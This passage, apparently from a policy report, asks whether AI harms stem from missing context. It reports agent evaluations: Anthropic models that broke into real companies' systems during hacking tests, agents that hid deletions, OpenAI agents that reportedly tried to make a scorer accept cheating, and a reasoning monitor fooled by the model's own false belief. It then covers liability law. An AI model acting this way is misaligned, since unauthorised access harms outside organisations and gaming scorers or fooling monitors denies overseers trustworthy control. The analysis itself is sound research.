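Owners could give a system much more information instead of limiting what it can do. Drexler's point that a narrow task doesn't require narrow knowledge applies well to agents built on language models, which have a good deal of information about hospitals and rent arrears before anyone adds a field for them. These agents also allow a partial test of whether context ignorance caused a harm. If an agent demonstrably had the relevant fact and did harm anyway, the lack of that fact wasn't the cause.

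In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for harm from agents that operate a desktop computer when nobody is trying to misuse or attack them. They started with 66 harmless tasks from a public benchmark. A language model described a harm that might plausibly occur during each task and slightly reworded the instruction to make that harm more likely, without requesting it. This produced 361 starting versions of the instructions. An agent attempted the task, and if it did no harm, a model reworded the instruction again, up to ten times.

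For the main results, the researchers kept only tasks that had led to no harm in five attempts with the original wording. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku eventually did something harmful for 72.5 percent of the starting versions that involved the operating system and 60.8 percent of those that involved several applications. An automatic evaluator rated the severity of about a tenth of the outcomes as high or critical. Three researchers checked a sample of the harms it had flagged, including some from a stronger model, and confirmed 79.5 percent. These figures measure how often a determined search finds a harmful wording, and are weak evidence of how often ordinary users would happen to write one.

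In one example, a user asks for a new account with restricted access, and the agent weakens a login setting for everybody on the machine. The agent could see that the setting applied to everyone, but it had no instruction to leave other users alone. Jones and colleagues found many failures of this kind, such as a vague request to tidy up that led an agent to delete too much. In this report's terms, the cause is usually a misspecified instruction, though one could also say that the agent didn't know what its user wanted, as with Christiano's system that buys apples for somebody who prefers oranges. More facts about the computer wouldn't have helped, but a default of changing as little as possible might have.

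### Telling strategy from mistakes

Jones and colleagues exclude ordinary mistakes, such as clicking Delete while trying to click Save. To tell the difference, they read the reasoning an agent writes as it works and look for signs that it meant to take the harmful step. They accept that written reasoning is an imperfect guide. Operator, an OpenAI agent, doesn't show its reasoning, so they had to judge it from its actions alone, which is much harder.

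Concealment is another clue. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) define *scheming* as the covert pursuit of goals that differ from what a system's developers or deployers want. They collected 183,420 transcripts of conversations and computer sessions that people had shared on X, scored them out of 9 for evidence of scheming or related behaviour, and kept those that scored at least 5. Removing duplicates left 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold.

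An agent that deletes a file and then hides the deletion probably knows its user would object, so not knowing this is an unlikely explanation for the deletion. However, the 698 incidents also include open disobedience, which the researchers call "scheming-related" because it could be a precursor to scheming. Open disobedience could come from a misunderstanding or from something worse. The sample also depends on what people choose to post, and some of the evidence is screenshots, which are easier to fake than a link to the original conversation.

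### What Anthropic's models took to be real

Researchers can test an agent's knowledge more directly if they have a full record of what it did and can run it again, as Anthropic has done with its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that three models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Each model had to find hidden text belonging to a fictional company. The instructions said that everything was a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

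The models interpreted what they found differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, and carried on. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, since its name matched the fictional target's.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, and wrote that its plan would then be unacceptable. It decided that it was in a simulation and went ahead.
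- An unreleased research model took the outside systems to be simulated for most of its run. It later concluded that one of them was real and stopped.

In July Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had believed what they were told. This is roughly a diagnosis of context ignorance. By contrast, the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face that month were trying to make their test's automatic scorer accept cheating, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a report on an inquiry conducted with METR, an AI evaluation organisation.

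On 9 September Anthropic revised its diagnosis. It said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It also described a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then its researchers had run a test much like the information test. They restarted a model partway through the record of an incident, changed what it had just read, and counted how often it still went ahead.

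| Model | What the researchers added | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Evidence that the internet was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A flat statement that the target was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |

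Opus 4.7 did not lack the fact that the company was real. When researchers interrupted the record to ask, the model answered in 89 percent of cases that the company was real, and in 75 percent that it had authorisation. Information about permission made a large difference. But a note forbidding access is an order as well as a fact, and the original instructions had set no limits on where the model could search, so a badly written instruction would explain the result as well as a missing fact would. When researchers asked who had given permission, the model acknowledged every time that nobody had, so it could have worked this out from the information it already had.

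Evidence that the internet was real raised the share of re-runs in which Mythos 5 said it was, or might be, real from about 11 to 88 percent, but the model was no less likely to go ahead. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1 percent of the evidence as coming from real systems. When the researchers showed each piece by itself to separate copies of the model, the copies judged 79 percent to come from real systems, so the model was capable of reading the evidence correctly.

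Only a flat statement stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22 percent of re-runs. The incident passes the information test if that statement was the missing fact, but fails if the evidence already contained the fact. The second reading fits the definition better, because a model that has written that its target may be real isn't acting suitably if it doesn't check. It is unclear which of the other causes to blame instead. Anthropic calls the behaviour biased reasoning and recklessness, and searched its training data for the source of the bias but found no definite origin.

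The research model's decision to stop looked like the best behaviour in the July account, but when researchers restarted the model from the same point, it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of re-runs. Replacing the real company's name with an invented one reduced this to zero, so the real name did have an effect, but it was rarely enough to make the model back off.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model still took unauthorised actions, which no misconfiguration can explain, so this test also counts against the July diagnosis. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases from testing and internal use, including one type in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real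 website when it shouldn't have.

All this evidence comes from a company studying its own products, and other language models graded most of the results. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents independently.

### Remedies for the agents

The most effective remedies here didn't require knowing what the models believed. Anthropic thinks none of the four incidents would have occurred if the tests had run without internet access, as intended.

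Letting the model give up also helped. In re-runs where the research model could end the task without a penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering that its proper target had gone offline. In the January incident, the model had broken its own target and tried to quit, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times before the session ended, and between attempts it broke into someone else's machine.

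Reminders were less reliable. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90 percent of re-runs, but when the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40 percent. A fact or order may have little influence a few steps after a system reads it, which is a reason to set important limits outside the instructions.

Some monitors can repeat the mistake of the system they check. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to the same false conclusion, that everything was simulated. A closed internet connection blocks access regardless of the model's reasoning.

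### Liability for defective products

Courts also have to choose a remedy, usually an order to pay compensation, and they don't always need to identify the cause first. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

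This definition can apply to failures from any of the four causes. A court has to consider, among other things, how people could foreseeably use the product, what other products they might connect to it, and whether it continues to learn after sale. A car that can't detect ice could be defective whether its makers forgot about ice, chose too weak a braking rule or wrote faulty code. An attacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm.

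Manufacturers do have one defence based on ignorance, but it doesn't depend on what information the machine had. They can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the older directive in 1997, and held that the standard was the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer or its industry knew.

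The directive would not help the man in hospital, however. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. It also applies mainly to manufacturers and importers. A deployer, the usual term for an organisation that merely uses a system, becomes liable under it only in special cases, such as after substantially modifying the product.

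### Duties about context

The EU's AI Act comes closer to naming missing context as a problem. Article 10(4) says that the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk AI system must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A system that decides benefit claims but was trained only on data from healthy claimants would probably break this rule. Article 26(4) says that deployers who control a system's input must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

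These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a new law has delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as deciding who gets benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The Act may not cover the simplest narrow-model systems at all, because it isn't meant to apply to software that only follows rules written entirely by people, such as stopping an allowance after two missed Mondays.

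### "The system could not have known"

Outside these special laws, a deployer's liability usually depends on whether its people took reasonable care. The system's lack of information then matters only as evidence of what those people knew. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight, while the correct policy was on another page of the airline's website. A Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

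A programmer's ignorance can sometimes help a system's owner. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a trading program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the going rate after a fault on the exchange left it without normal prices. The exchange reversed the trades, arguing that the buyers had made an obvious mistake. A majority of the judges held that when a program only follows fixed rules, courts should consider what its programmer knew. The programmer had set a fallback price for times when data was missing but hadn't expected it to exploit anyone's mistake, so the exchange had been wrong to cancel the trades.

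A person harmed by an agent may never get to use these arguments. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that people can usually see what an agent did to them but not who deployed it. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the source.

### Ignorance as an excuse

Missing context therefore looks like a convenient excuse. Blaming a missing fact sounds more innocent than admitting to a bad rule, even when the organisation chose not to collect the fact, as in Robodebt. Anthropic's first account of its incidents also put more weight than its second on what the models had been told. An investigator who too quickly accepts missing context as the cause may fail to hold the responsible people accountable.

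But saying what information was missing can also blame someone for not providing it. In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews to take shelter, but the tugs had no working receivers, and most tug owners didn't supply them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the American judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable for the crews' ignorance of the weather, because a receiver was cheap and a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

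Hand later put the general idea as an inequality in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. When the precaution consists of looking something up, this becomes a test of whether someone had a duty to find out.

Suppose, as before, that 10 of every 100 claimants who miss two Mondays are ill, and that a wrongful stop does £300 of harm. Stopping a payment without checking then does £30 of harm on average. If a search of the hospital database costs £2 and finds everyone who is ill, the office should make it, and if it doesn't, not knowing is its own fault. If the search costs £40, the office has a better excuse, although a cheap letter might still be worth sending. To avoid hindsight bias, the calculation should use the probability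 the office could have estimated beforehand.

HMRC clearly fails this test for its own payroll records, but it has a much better excuse for the drive home from Dublin.
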